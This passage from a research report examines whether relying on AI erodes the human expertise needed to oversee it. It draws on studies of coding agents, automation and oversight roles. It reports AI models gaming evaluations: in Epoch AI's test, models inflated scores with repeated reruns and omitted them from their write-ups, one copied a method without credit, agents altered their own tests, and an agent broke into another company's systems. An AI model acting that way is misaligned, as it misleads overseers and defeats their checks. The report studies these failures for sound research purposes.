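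Developers who had worked in few languages expanded the most into new ones. Among the more active half of the sample, they started about one extra new language on average, against 0.3 for those who already worked in many. Specialists have more languages left to try, so the difference needn't mean they are better at using agents. Quispe and Xu's model also predicts that people with more general ability will expand further, as Huang, Jin and Li would expect. The study doesn't test this well, because it uses the amount of code someone had published as a stand-in for ability. By that measure the result was the opposite, since the less active developers expanded more.

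Anthropic found that people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks in Claude Code almost as often as software engineers did. People with more expertise in the subject of their task got more work out of each instruction and succeeded more often, though experts were only modestly ahead of intermediate users. These results suggest that training as a programmer matters less than it did, while knowing the subject of the program still helps. But people choose their own tasks, so an accountant who automates a spreadsheet and an engineer who rebuilds a payment system can have the same success rate even if their skill differs.

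### Which developers are most exposed

Whether someone loses a skill, or never gains it, depends on which tasks they hand to AI, whether they could already do those tasks, and whether they still sometimes do them themselves. The table applies these conditions to five kinds of work. Most of the entries are inferences from the evidence so far, since no study has tested how all five groups perform without AI.

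| | What they hand over | Had the skill before | Still practise it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors | Fixing errors, first drafts, questions to colleagues | No | Little | Never-skilling |
| Specialists in their own field | Routine coding | Yes | Partly, through design and correction | Slow atrophy of the routine part |
| Engineers outside their field | Most of the work specific to the field | No | No | Mistaking output for knowledge |
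| Researchers | Writing and running experiments | Usually | Choice of problems, yes; execution, less | Atrophy in execution |
| Managers of agents | Nearly all the coding and some of the review | Usually | Hardly at all | Atrophy |

The same person can belong to several of these groups in one day. A database engineer may use an old skill to correct Claude's database code in the morning, then have Claude build a web page in the afternoon while using almost no skill of their own.

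Juniors probably have the most to lose, because they have no earlier practice to fall back on. One senior engineer at Anthropic said they used AI mainly where they already knew what the answer should look like, and had learned that by programming "the hard way". Juniors may also be handing over more of their work. DX's *AI Impact Report*, which uses data from a company that sells software for measuring developers' work, found that in early 2026 juniors had overtaken the most senior engineers in time saved with AI. Saving time doesn't necessarily mean learning less, and a junior who uses the time to find out why the code works could end up ahead. How employers train juniors will therefore matter. In December 2025, Anthropic said it was looking at how to support its engineers' professional development and was helping the outside organisation CodePath adapt its computer science courses. This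 work was still at the stage of plans and early steps, and had no results yet.

Specialists are better protected against losing skill as long as they keep correcting the AI in a field they know, like the senior patent lawyers who improved. Engineers working outside their field and the non-technical staff who now take on coding work at OpenAI have no skill in that work to lose. They risk overconfidence instead, which the consultants who did data science with ChatGPT also showed.

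Researchers still choose the problems, the part of the work that AI does worst. A senior researcher's sense of which experiments are worth running probably came from running many of them, including many that failed. If so, researchers who already have that sense can keep using it for years, but new ones may find it harder to acquire. Anthropic's tests of research measure the models' ability, so they can't show whether new researchers are having this difficulty.

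Developers who manage agents have handed over the most work to AI. At OpenAI, three engineers, later seven, directed agents that built a product from an empty repository. After five months it contained about a million lines of code, or roughly 1,400 to 3,200 lines per engineer per working day. Epoch AI, a research group, used AI models to estimate how long the work in OpenAI's public Codex code would take an experienced developer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth.

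These engineers practise specifying work and judging results, and may be getting better at both, but they get very little practice at writing code. The Polish endoscopists still did about 34 examinations each without AI in the three months when their detection rate fell, whereas an engineer who hasn't written code for five months has had no comparable practice. The engineer's position is closer to that of the accountants who forgot routine tasks, but the accountants had relied on their software for more than ten years, and few engineers have worked this way for even two.

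## How well people catch AI errors, and whether expertise helps

Engineers who direct AI agents may still judge code well after they stop writing it, because making something and judging it are different skills. Many readers can tell that a chapter drags without being able to write a better one, and checking a finished sudoku takes far less time than solving it. Judging is harder when the fault is an omission. A contract may look complete to most people, while a lawyer who has drafted hundreds notices that it doesn't say who pays if the goods arrive late.

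The experiments on creative work measured the quality of people's stories, songs and pictures, so they don't show who should oversee AI. Someone who gets a better story out of AI than a novelist does may be no better than the novelist at noticing contradictions in the plot. Eisenmann and colleagues asked artists and laypeople to choose between AI images, but the images were too similar to test anyone's judgement.

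A good checker flags faulty work and leaves sound work alone. In the invented example below, AI writes 100 reports, and 20 of them contain a serious error.

| Invented example | Wrong reports flagged, of 20 | Sound reports flagged, of 80 | Share of flags that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| Able outsider | 16 | 32 | 33% |
| Expert in a hurry | 6 | 2 | 75% |

The outsider catches as many errors as the expert but flags twice as many reports, and someone has to investigate each flag. The hurried expert raises the most reliable flags but misses 14 errors. A study of oversight therefore needs to report both how many errors people catch and how often they raise a false alarm. Few of the studies people cite about oversight measure either directly.

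### When people and AI decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In over 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. People who could always tell good advice from bad would never do worse than the AI, so the shortfall suggests that they often can't.

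The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and averaged 0.27 standard deviations. In tasks where people created something, people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.19 standard deviations. Only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The results for decision tasks are more relevant to oversight because checking usually ends in a decision to accept or reject.

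People and AI together did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations, when people were better than the AI at the task, but they did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations, when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with tasks from a single study, which used the same kind of participants, the same interface and an equally accurate AI for each task.

| Correct answers | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
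|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A rough calculation, which assumes that people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, shows how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's when only one was right. This would have happened on about 48% of the hotel reviews. To reach 69% accuracy overall, people must have picked the right answer in about 60% of those cases, while always following the AI would have been right in 69% of them. With the birds, people picked the right answer in about 86% of such cases, while always trusting themselves would have been right in only 61%.

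Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. If so, expertise should help people oversee AI. But their example compares two tasks, rather than experts and novices on the same task. Similar participants were good at identifying birds and poor at spotting fake hotel reviews, so the study can't show how a professional fraud investigator would have done with the reviews.

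Most of the systems in those experiments were not generative. In October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the results, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. The overall pattern was the same. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments.

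In the new analysis, working with generative AI no longer gave people a large gain where they were stronger than the AI on their own, which matters for experts. Older systems usually gave a label or a score, while a language model gives its wrong answers in confident prose, often with reasons. That might make it harder for a capable person to know when to ignore it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style as a sign of accuracy. But people in the new analysis gained more when the AI explained itself, which had made no difference in the earlier one. Combinations also did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas to test in experiments, because tasks and participants also differed between the studies.

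These averages aren't enough to conclude that people should stop checking AI that outperforms them, because they mostly count every mistake equally. An organisation may want a checker mainly for rare, serious mistakes. A doctor who wrongly overrules the software in a few harmless cases but stops one fatal prescription has lowered the average accuracy but still done what the checker is there to do. The averages can't show whether people are good at catching such mistakes.

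### Confidence and effort

People also differ in how hard they look for errors. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers and collected 936 examples of how they used generative AI at work. According to Riva and colleagues' summary, people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more.

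This fits the idea that expertise protects people from accepting bad output, since experts usually have more reason to trust themselves. But some people are confident without being experts, because they don't know what they are missing. The survey also can't show whether trusting AI makes people think less or whether people who prefer not to think too hard are quicker to trust it. Thinking less can even be sensible when the AI is reliable and the stakes are low. And the survey recorded how people described their own thinking, not how many errors they caught. The endoscopists who found fewer adenomas after AI arrived may have relaxed in a similar way, but the evidence for that drop comes from hospital records rather than self-reports.

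In a small pilot study, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) compared whether people believed their answers were right with whether they were. They gave students and staff at a German university four maths problems, ranging from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem with several constraints. The last of three rounds had 23 participants, nearly all of whom used AI daily. In that round, the share of correct answers fell from 95% on the easiest problem to 48% on the hardest. On the hardest, the share who believed their answer was right was about 35 percentage points higher than the share who were right, and about 14 points higher than the share who thought they could prove it.

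If the pattern is real, some people believed the answer even though they knew they couldn't check it. But the study had no comparison group, so the same overconfidence might appear without AI. Only people who had used ChatGPT on a problem answered the questions about belief and proof, so the percentages may be based on partly different groups of people.

### How experienced developers check coding agents

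Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) note in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that laws requiring human oversight tend to assume it is feasible. They interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 to find out what people actually do. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

Developers did much of their checking before the agent had written anything. They agreed on a plan with it, split the work into pieces small enough to test, and listed actions it must never take, such as deleting certain files. They rarely watched it work, and they relied on shortcuts to review the result afterwards. Some judged the work by the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Developers also skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd.

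Developers tended to trust the agent most when they worked with a programming language or library they didn't know, where they were least able to check its work. One released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit", but admitted to being no judge of Go. Another participant gave two different agents the same task and felt safer when they agreed, though both agents may miss the same errors.

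Passing tests are good evidence only about what the tests cover. Suppose an agent writes code to transfer money between accounts, and the code passes a test that moves $10. If nobody tests a transfer larger than the balance, the code may let the account fall below zero. People who have worked on payment systems are more likely to think of that case. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if the tests captured everything the product should do. That may be true, but writing those tests would still take expertise. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) adds that agents may alter their own tests.

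Developers have good reasons for taking shortcuts. The case study cites a developer whose code changes grew from a few hundred lines a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after they adopted agents. At an illustrative speed of 400 lines an hour, reading 15,000 lines would take more than 37 hours. Code is also harder to read when someone else wrote it. One developer in the interviews wanted to change something as small as a font size and spent quite a while working out how the agent's code was organised. The case study also describes an experiment in which people with coding agents did better on a first task but understood the code less. When they later had to extend the code without an agent, they lost most of their advantage.

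Some participants matched their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent run freely on a demo. Nobody counted the errors they caught or missed, and developers describing their habits in an interview may leave out the careless ones or exaggerate the careful ones. Even so, the interviews show why a test of an expert's ability to find errors can be a poor guide to how many the expert finds on a busy day, which is what an employer depends on.

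### Research that looked finished

Research is harder to check than most code because often no test can show whether a conclusion is right. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, $3,000 to run the model, and extra computing for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help and wrote complete papers. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

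Their objections required different kinds of knowledge. One agent had tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal of that kind could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap", and a careful reader from another field could probably have noticed that problem too. Nguyen also objected that the work largely repeated earlier papers, which only someone who knows those papers would notice.

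The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than outside reviewers. But an AI reviewer that saw only the finished papers found many of the same faults. It mixed serious faults with trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats when they should have started again. For these agents too, finding faults and doing better work were separate skills. The AI reviewer never recommended accepting either paper, but both were poor, so we can't tell whether it would have recognised a good one or how often it raises false alarms.

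In a test by Epoch AI, some of the problems were hard to see in the write-ups. Epoch AI asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method look better because the best of many scores is usually a lucky one. With ten runs of a method that does nothing, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true one.

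The models' records contained evidence that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented existing ideas as new. The researchers therefore had to check every result themselves. An expert who had only the write-ups might well have missed the reruns, while someone with ordinary training in statistics and access to the records could have found them.

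Knowledge of the field mattered more with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It got the highest score on the task with a method based on a partial copy of the human one, which was apparently in its training data. It didn't mention the source, so someone who had never heard of the human method would have had little chance of noticing the copying.

### When the expert is wrong

In theoretical physics, some apparent AI errors turned out to be the experts' own. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems with definite answers, each of which would typically take a leading expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they rechecked these with the physicists who had written the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists'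 solutions, and the corrected solutions agreed with the model's. They found the errors because the answers didn't match, without the model pointing them out.

Weaker models made some errors that an expert would have spotted quickly. For example, two of these models used formulas for five-dimensional space in a problem about four dimensions. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, made subtler errors. If this pattern holds more widely, checkers will need more expertise as models improve, because the errors that are easy to spot will disappear first.

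Better models also change how an expert should interpret a disagreement with the model. Suppose an expert gets 6% of problems wrong, and these mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

| Invented example | Model wrong on 20% of problems | Model wrong on 2% of problems |
|---|---|---|
| They disagree | 24.8% of problems | 7.9% of problems |
| Expert is right when they disagree | 76% of the time | 24% of the time |
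| Model is right when they disagree | 19% of the time | 75% of the time |

(In the remaining cases, both are wrong in different ways.) An expert who overrules the AI at every disagreement will usually be right with the weaker model, but would do harm with the stronger one. It would be better to treat a disagreement as a reason to look again, as the physicists did. They could do that because they had already worked out their own answer, which takes far longer than reading the model's. An organisation that doesn't have time to do this for everything could do it for a sample.

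### Whether expertise helps

These studies suggest that what expertise adds depends on the kind of error. The evidence is only indirect, because none of them gave the same AI output, some of it faulty, to both experts in the field and equally able people from other fields. The right-hand column is a judgement based on the cases, since nobody measured who could have caught each error.

| Error | What a checker probably needs most |
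|---|---|
| Concluding from a few failed attempts that nothing can work | General reasoning |
| Reporting lucky reruns as progress | Access to the records, and some statistics |
| Presenting an existing idea as new | Knowledge of the field |
| Using a formula outside the conditions where it holds | Knowledge of the field |
| Missing a case that no test covers | Experience of what goes wrong in such systems |

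General ability helps somewhat with the first two. With the others, an able outsider could try to make up the difference by looking things up or asking a second AI, but would first have to suspect that something was wrong. Outsiders are at less of a disadvantage when they make things with AI. A person who asks for a story needs to recognise only one good version, while a person responsible for catching errors has to think of the many ways the work could be bad.

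Mitchell and colleagues cite several studies in which even experts relied too much on AI. They think the risk is greatest just outside an expert's speciality, as with the developer who released a feature in Go. By contrast, the senior patent lawyers who did well at correcting a faulty AI draft were working in their own field.

An experiment could settle this if it included several kinds of error and plenty of sound work, and measured each person's general ability as well as their expertise. Researchers could then estimate how many more errors people catch, and how many fewer false alarms they raise, for each extra standard deviation of either trait. They would also need to vary how much time people have. If experts do much better than outsiders in an unhurried test but skim as much as outsiders do under time pressure, giving experts more time could matter more than finding better experts.

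### Making people think first

Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. One remedy, called cognitive forcing, is to ask for the person's answer first or add another step that makes them stop and think. According to Riva and colleagues, experiments have found that such steps reduce overreliance on AI recommendations, but that people like using the system less.

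An extra step that reduces overreliance doesn't necessarily reduce mistakes. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. Without the step, the reviewer accepts 14 of the wrong ones and rejects two of the right ones, for a total of 16 mistakes. With it, the reviewer accepts nine of the wrong ones but rejects seven of the right ones, again making 16 mistakes. The step is worthwhile if accepting a bad recommendation does more damage than rejecting a good one, as it might with a dangerous drug, but otherwise it isn't worth the time.

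The result probably also depends on how good the person's own answer is. Someone who classifies birds correctly 81% of the time has a useful answer to compare with the AI's. People who recognise fake hotel reviews 55% of the time do only slightly better than a coin toss, and asking for their opinion first could make them more attached to a wrong answer. If so, cognitive forcing helps people use expertise they already have but does little for those who have none.

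The dislike matters too, because people may rush through a step that annoys them or stop using the tool. A hospital or software team could limit the annoyance by asking staff for an independent answer only when a mistake would be serious and in a few randomly chosen routine cases. The random cases would also let it estimate how often the AI is wrong and how often staff would have noticed.

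## Which human oversight roles lose the skill they depend on

Asking staff for an independent answer is useful only while they can still give a good one. In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about operators of industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation gradually takes that ability away. Once a computer controls the plant, the operator's remaining jobs are to check that the system works and to take over when it doesn't. Taking over requires skill at running the plant by hand, which fades without use. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running does.

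Operators' knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They learn it mainly by trying things and seeing the results, so a classroom course is a poor substitute. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, "which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have".

Even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. So an alarm has to detect problems, and someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator also faces what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", because they have little basis for judging which of its decisions to accept.

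Her paper is an argument about how people work, and it doesn't measure how far operators' skills declined. Studies of pilots provide some measurements. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a test of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a landing approach by hand than total flying experience was. The study was observational, so pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often. In simulator research that Gan and Gan also cite, pilots who relied on automation kept their physical control of the aircraft better than the thinking skills that manual flying requires. If the same holds in other fields, people who oversee AI are at particular risk of losing skill, because their work is nearly all thinking.

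### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to supervise it while pursuing their own goal. The agent produces plans, actions and text faster than anyone can review them, and asks for permission so often that people stop reading the requests. The person also does less of the task and gets out of practice.

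Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a feedback loop, though they don't report measuring it. Companies train models partly on whether people approve of the results. If tired people approve whatever looks confident and is easy to skim, training may favour that style, which would make later errors harder to notice.

The paper answers three objections. The first is that the effects are small and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It replies that search engines give people results to judge, whereas agents take actions that people are supposed to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The paper partly agrees, but points out that explanations help only people who read them critically, and that no interface can prevent fatigue on a long shift. The third is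 that well-aligned AI won't need oversight. The paper replies that nobody has shown this, that laws and safety policies require oversight now, and that training on human approval works only if people approve the right things.

The reply about tools is convincing. The reply about adaptation is weaker, because much of its evidence is self-reports and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, neither of which measures how well people catch errors. The slogan also goes too far, because the senior patent lawyers who had spent three months judging an AI tool's suggestions corrected a faulty draft better than those who hadn't. Overseeing AI can apparently build a skill if it makes people use that skill, though repeatedly clicking "approve" probably doesn't build one.

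### Four conditions for oversight to erode

Huang and colleagues found that expertise counts for less in creative output when people have AI. For that to weaken human oversight in some line of work, four more things have to be true:

1. The overseer's role needs domain expertise.
2. People acquire and keep that expertise by doing the work.
3. AI has taken over the work.
4. Nothing else gives people equivalent practice.

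The argument fails for any role where one of these four premises is false. Even if each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only 41%.

The evidence for the first condition is only indirect. There is more evidence for the second, including from the pilots, the accountants who forgot routine tasks, and the developers who learned less about a programming library when AI helped them. But people can also learn without doing the real job. Gan and Gan cite a meta-analysis in medical education which found that deliberate practice on simulators taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training.

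Studies have measured the third condition best, though mainly for software and at a few AI companies. The fourth is the hardest to test, because researchers would have to record what practice people get and then test the same people without AI. Gan and Gan conclude that no existing evidence isolates the effect of a change in practice on people's later ability to catch errors on their own.

### How the roles differ

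*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks, and divides it into three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist who corrects an AI report on one patient provides real-time oversight. A developer who notices the system getting worse across thousands of patients and retrains it provides systemic oversight. A compliance officer who uses patients' reports to enforce the rules provides compliance oversight.

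Gaube and colleagues describe a dilemma in which using AI may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it. This is probably most serious in real-time oversight, where someone has to judge a particular scan or piece of code. A developer who tracks error rates needs knowledge of statistics and the system more than skill at reading scans.

The table applies the four conditions to particular roles. "Measured" means a study measured the point in this kind of work, "inferred" means the point follows from related evidence or an argument, and "unknown" means there is too little evidence to infer anything.

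| Role | Needs domain expertise | People learn it by doing the work | AI has taken over the work | No other practice replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code reviewers | Yes (inferred) | Yes (measured in one short trial) | Mostly, at some AI companies (measured) | Partly true, since reviewing gives some practice (inferred) |
| People who approve agents' actions | Depends on the action (inferred) | Partly (inferred) | Yes, for much coding (measured) | Probably true (inferred) |
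| Safety evaluators | Partly (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Partly (inferred) | Unknown |
| Biologists who grade AI answers | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Unknown | Probably false while they still do research (inferred) |
| Security experts who grade AI answers | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Partly, starting with entry-level work (inferred) | Unknown |
| Research reviewers | For some errors (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Partly (inferred) | Unknown |
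| Incident responders | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Partly (inferred) | Unknown |

Code reviewers most clearly risk losing the skill they depend on. AI writes most of the new code at some companies, and Anthropic's engineers already worry about losing the ability to check it. Today's reviewers resemble Bainbridge's former manual operators. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed were experienced, and most probably learned to code before agents existed. Their shortcuts may work fairly well because they know from experience where code tends to break. Nobody yet knows how well the same shortcuts would work for a reviewer who learned to program with an agent.

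People who approve agents' actions rely more on general ability and alertness, and their attention is likely to fail long before their skill does. Almost anyone can see that an agent shouldn't delete a company's customer database, though it takes expertise to see that a harmless-looking change to a settings file would make customer records public. Someone who has stopped reading the requests will miss both, whatever they know.

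Safety evaluators, who test whether a model behaves dangerously, also rely heavily on general ability. They have to design fair comparisons and consider what else could explain a result, skills that carry over between fields. They need domain expertise when the danger is technical. For example, an able outsider can't tell whether a proposed laboratory procedure would work, so AI companies ask biologists. A biologist who grades a model's answers part-time and works in a laboratory the rest of the week still gets plenty of practice, provided AI doesn't take over the laboratory work.

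Security expertise is more at risk. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, argue that newcomers learn by scanning for weaknesses, sorting alerts and reading logs, and that they lose this training if AI does all of it. They don't measure anyone's skill, and one of their examples suggests that AI can also create practice. AI-generated reports of security flaws flooded the maintainers of cURL, a widely used networking tool, and the share that were valid fell from about 15% to 5% in 2025. The reports later improved so much that the maintainers were spending hours a day on good ones. The maintainers now get more practice at judging reports, though they were already experts.

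Research reviewers need to know the field to catch some errors, such as an old idea presented as new, but not others. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, argues that human review is itself a check, so someone has to establish how reliable it is. Projects often promise a "human in the loop" without specifying what that person verifies or tracking how often they are right.

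The number of reviewers is a poor guide to the workload of the people who weigh their reviews. Gan and Gan report that submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference, rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, partly because a new rule required authors to review. But the number of area chairs, who weigh conflicting reviews and help decide which papers to accept, grew by only 31.9%, so the average number of papers each handled rose from 11.6 to 14.1.

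Incident responders have the job most like taking over a plant. They must handle an unusual situation quickly, possibly without their normal tools. Happe and colleagues describe a case at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after an OpenAI agent broke into its systems. The team wanted to investigate with one of Anthropic's models, but the model's safeguards against hacking made it refuse, so the team switched to a model with downloadable weights. A team with no such alternative would have had to read the logs itself, which it could have done only if its members still knew how.

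### Moving the checks to machines

Human skill matters less for oversight if machines can do the checking. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes tasks by how easy their results are to verify, with mathematical proofs and formally verified code at the easy end and open-ended research at the hard end.

Proof checkers such as Lean let people verify a proof without reading its steps, trusting its author or even understanding it. A person or an AI writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or results already proved. People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant.

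It can be hard to tell whether a proved statement covers everything its users wanted. Suppose a bank wants proof that a program sorts payments by date, and an AI proves that the program's output is always in date order. A program that deletes every payment and returns an empty list would also pass, because an empty list is never out of order. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same payments as the input. Machine checking saves experts time, because checking one statement is much faster than checking a long proof, but someone who knows what the program is for and how it could go wrong still has to check the statement.

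No source here measures how much safety work machines could check by proof. Proof works best for software with a precise requirement, such as a permission system that must never let an agent change files outside one folder. Even then, the proof depends on assumptions about the rest of the computer.

Machines can verify only part of an experiment. Tomašev and colleagues describe cryptographic proofs that a particular program ran correctly on a particular input. Such a proof could stop an agent from inventing a score, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had run the same program nine other times and reported only the best result. The models in Epoch AI's test came close to doing this.

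Other questions can't be written as formal statements to prove in Lean, such as whether a model will behave well in situations nobody has thought of, or whether an answer about biology is dangerous. Machine checking could therefore help code reviewers, who are the most exposed to skill loss, but it would do much less for people who grade answers or review research.

A second AI model can check a wider range of work than Lean can, but it can be wrong, and relying on it may weaken the people who are supposed to step in when it fails. Gan and Gan have a mathematical model of this. An organisation's ability to tell faulty work from sound work comes from three sources:

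sensitivity² = basic evidence + human skill + automated checker

Sensitivity is zero for pure guessing and rises as the organisation catches more errors at the same rate of false alarms. Human skill fades unless the organisation pays for practice and training. While the automated checker is working, a given amount of human skill catches fewer extra errors as the checker improves. An organisation that wants to minimise its total costs, including the harm from missed errors, therefore maintains less skill when it has a better checker.

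The table shows three simulated organisations after a long period in which the checker worked. All have a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the basic evidence is worth 0.25.

| Simulated result | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the checker | 2.25 | 6.25 | 16 |
| Human skill maintained | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
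| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught after ten periods without it | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

When the best checker fails, the staff catch 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that people without special training would catch. They recover within ten periods because the organisation starts retraining at once.

Over the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker, so it isn't being careless. But during failures it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other. If an error during a failure could kill someone, the organisation may want a minimum standard as well as a good average. In the simulation, requiring staff to be able to catch at least half of all errors without the checker would add about 15% to its costs. The organisation could also accept more false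 alarms during a failure. Raising the rate from 5% to 20% would increase the share of errors caught at the start of the failure from 21.5% to 50.6%.

These figures come from assumptions rather than data from real organisations. The main assumption is that people and the checker can substitute for each other. If a checker instead produces warnings that only an expert can interpret, a better checker could make expertise more valuable. The model also fits an AI reviewer better than it fits Lean, which a team can run on its own computers and which is much less likely to become unavailable.

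### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the AI Act's main rule on human oversight. Companies that make high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
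- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities may be exempt. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

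Gan and Gan point out that neither article specifies how people should stay competent once AI does the routine work. A hospital could appoint an excellent radiologist in the first year, let the AI read nearly every scan, and have a much less practised overseer by the fifth. The duty to assign competent people arguably continues after the appointment, but the text doesn't require a minimum amount of practice or a test of how well the overseer works without AI.

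The requirement about automation bias may also achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law concentrates on the makers of AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. They also think a duty to make people aware of the bias would be hard to enforce. A caseworker may understand automation bias and still accept the AI's recommendations because the office expects 60 decisions a day. According to research that Gan and Gan cite, experts have the bias too, and training and instructions haven't prevented it.

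These duties don't apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment moved the date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and education, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the date as 2 August 2028. Even then, the rules will leave out most of the roles in the table, because reviewing code or research isn't in itself a high-risk use under the Act. Employers have at least a year to decide how to keep their overseers in practice, and many employers will have no legal duty to do so.

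### Remedies and how well anyone has tested them

The oldest proposal is to make people do some of the work themselves. Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI for people who oversee agents, and some engineers at Anthropic already do this on their own initiative.

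Other industries have made practice compulsory. Gan and Gan report that US nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning, and every operator takes an annual test. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Encouragement alone seems to achieve less. The US aviation regulator urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later government auditors found that the regulator could not tell how often they did.

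No trial has tested whether regular unaided work preserves people's ability to catch AI errors. Evidence from pilots suggests it does, but that evidence is only correlational. The amount and timing of practice probably matter too. Suppose skill fades by 10% a month and new training takes four months to have any effect. To still have enough skill when the training takes effect, staff would have to start with 1/0.9⁴, or about 1.52, times the minimum they need. Retraining people only after the AI fails would be too late for decisions made in the first few months.

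Rotation means moving people between tasks, or between working with AI and without it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it against both fatigue and loss of skill. The endoscopists studied by Budzyń and colleagues followed a rough version of it, doing some examinations with AI and others without, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, mixing aided and unaided work isn't always enough to preserve skill. But the study wasn't designed to test rotation, and the doctors might have done worse if they had used AI for every patient.

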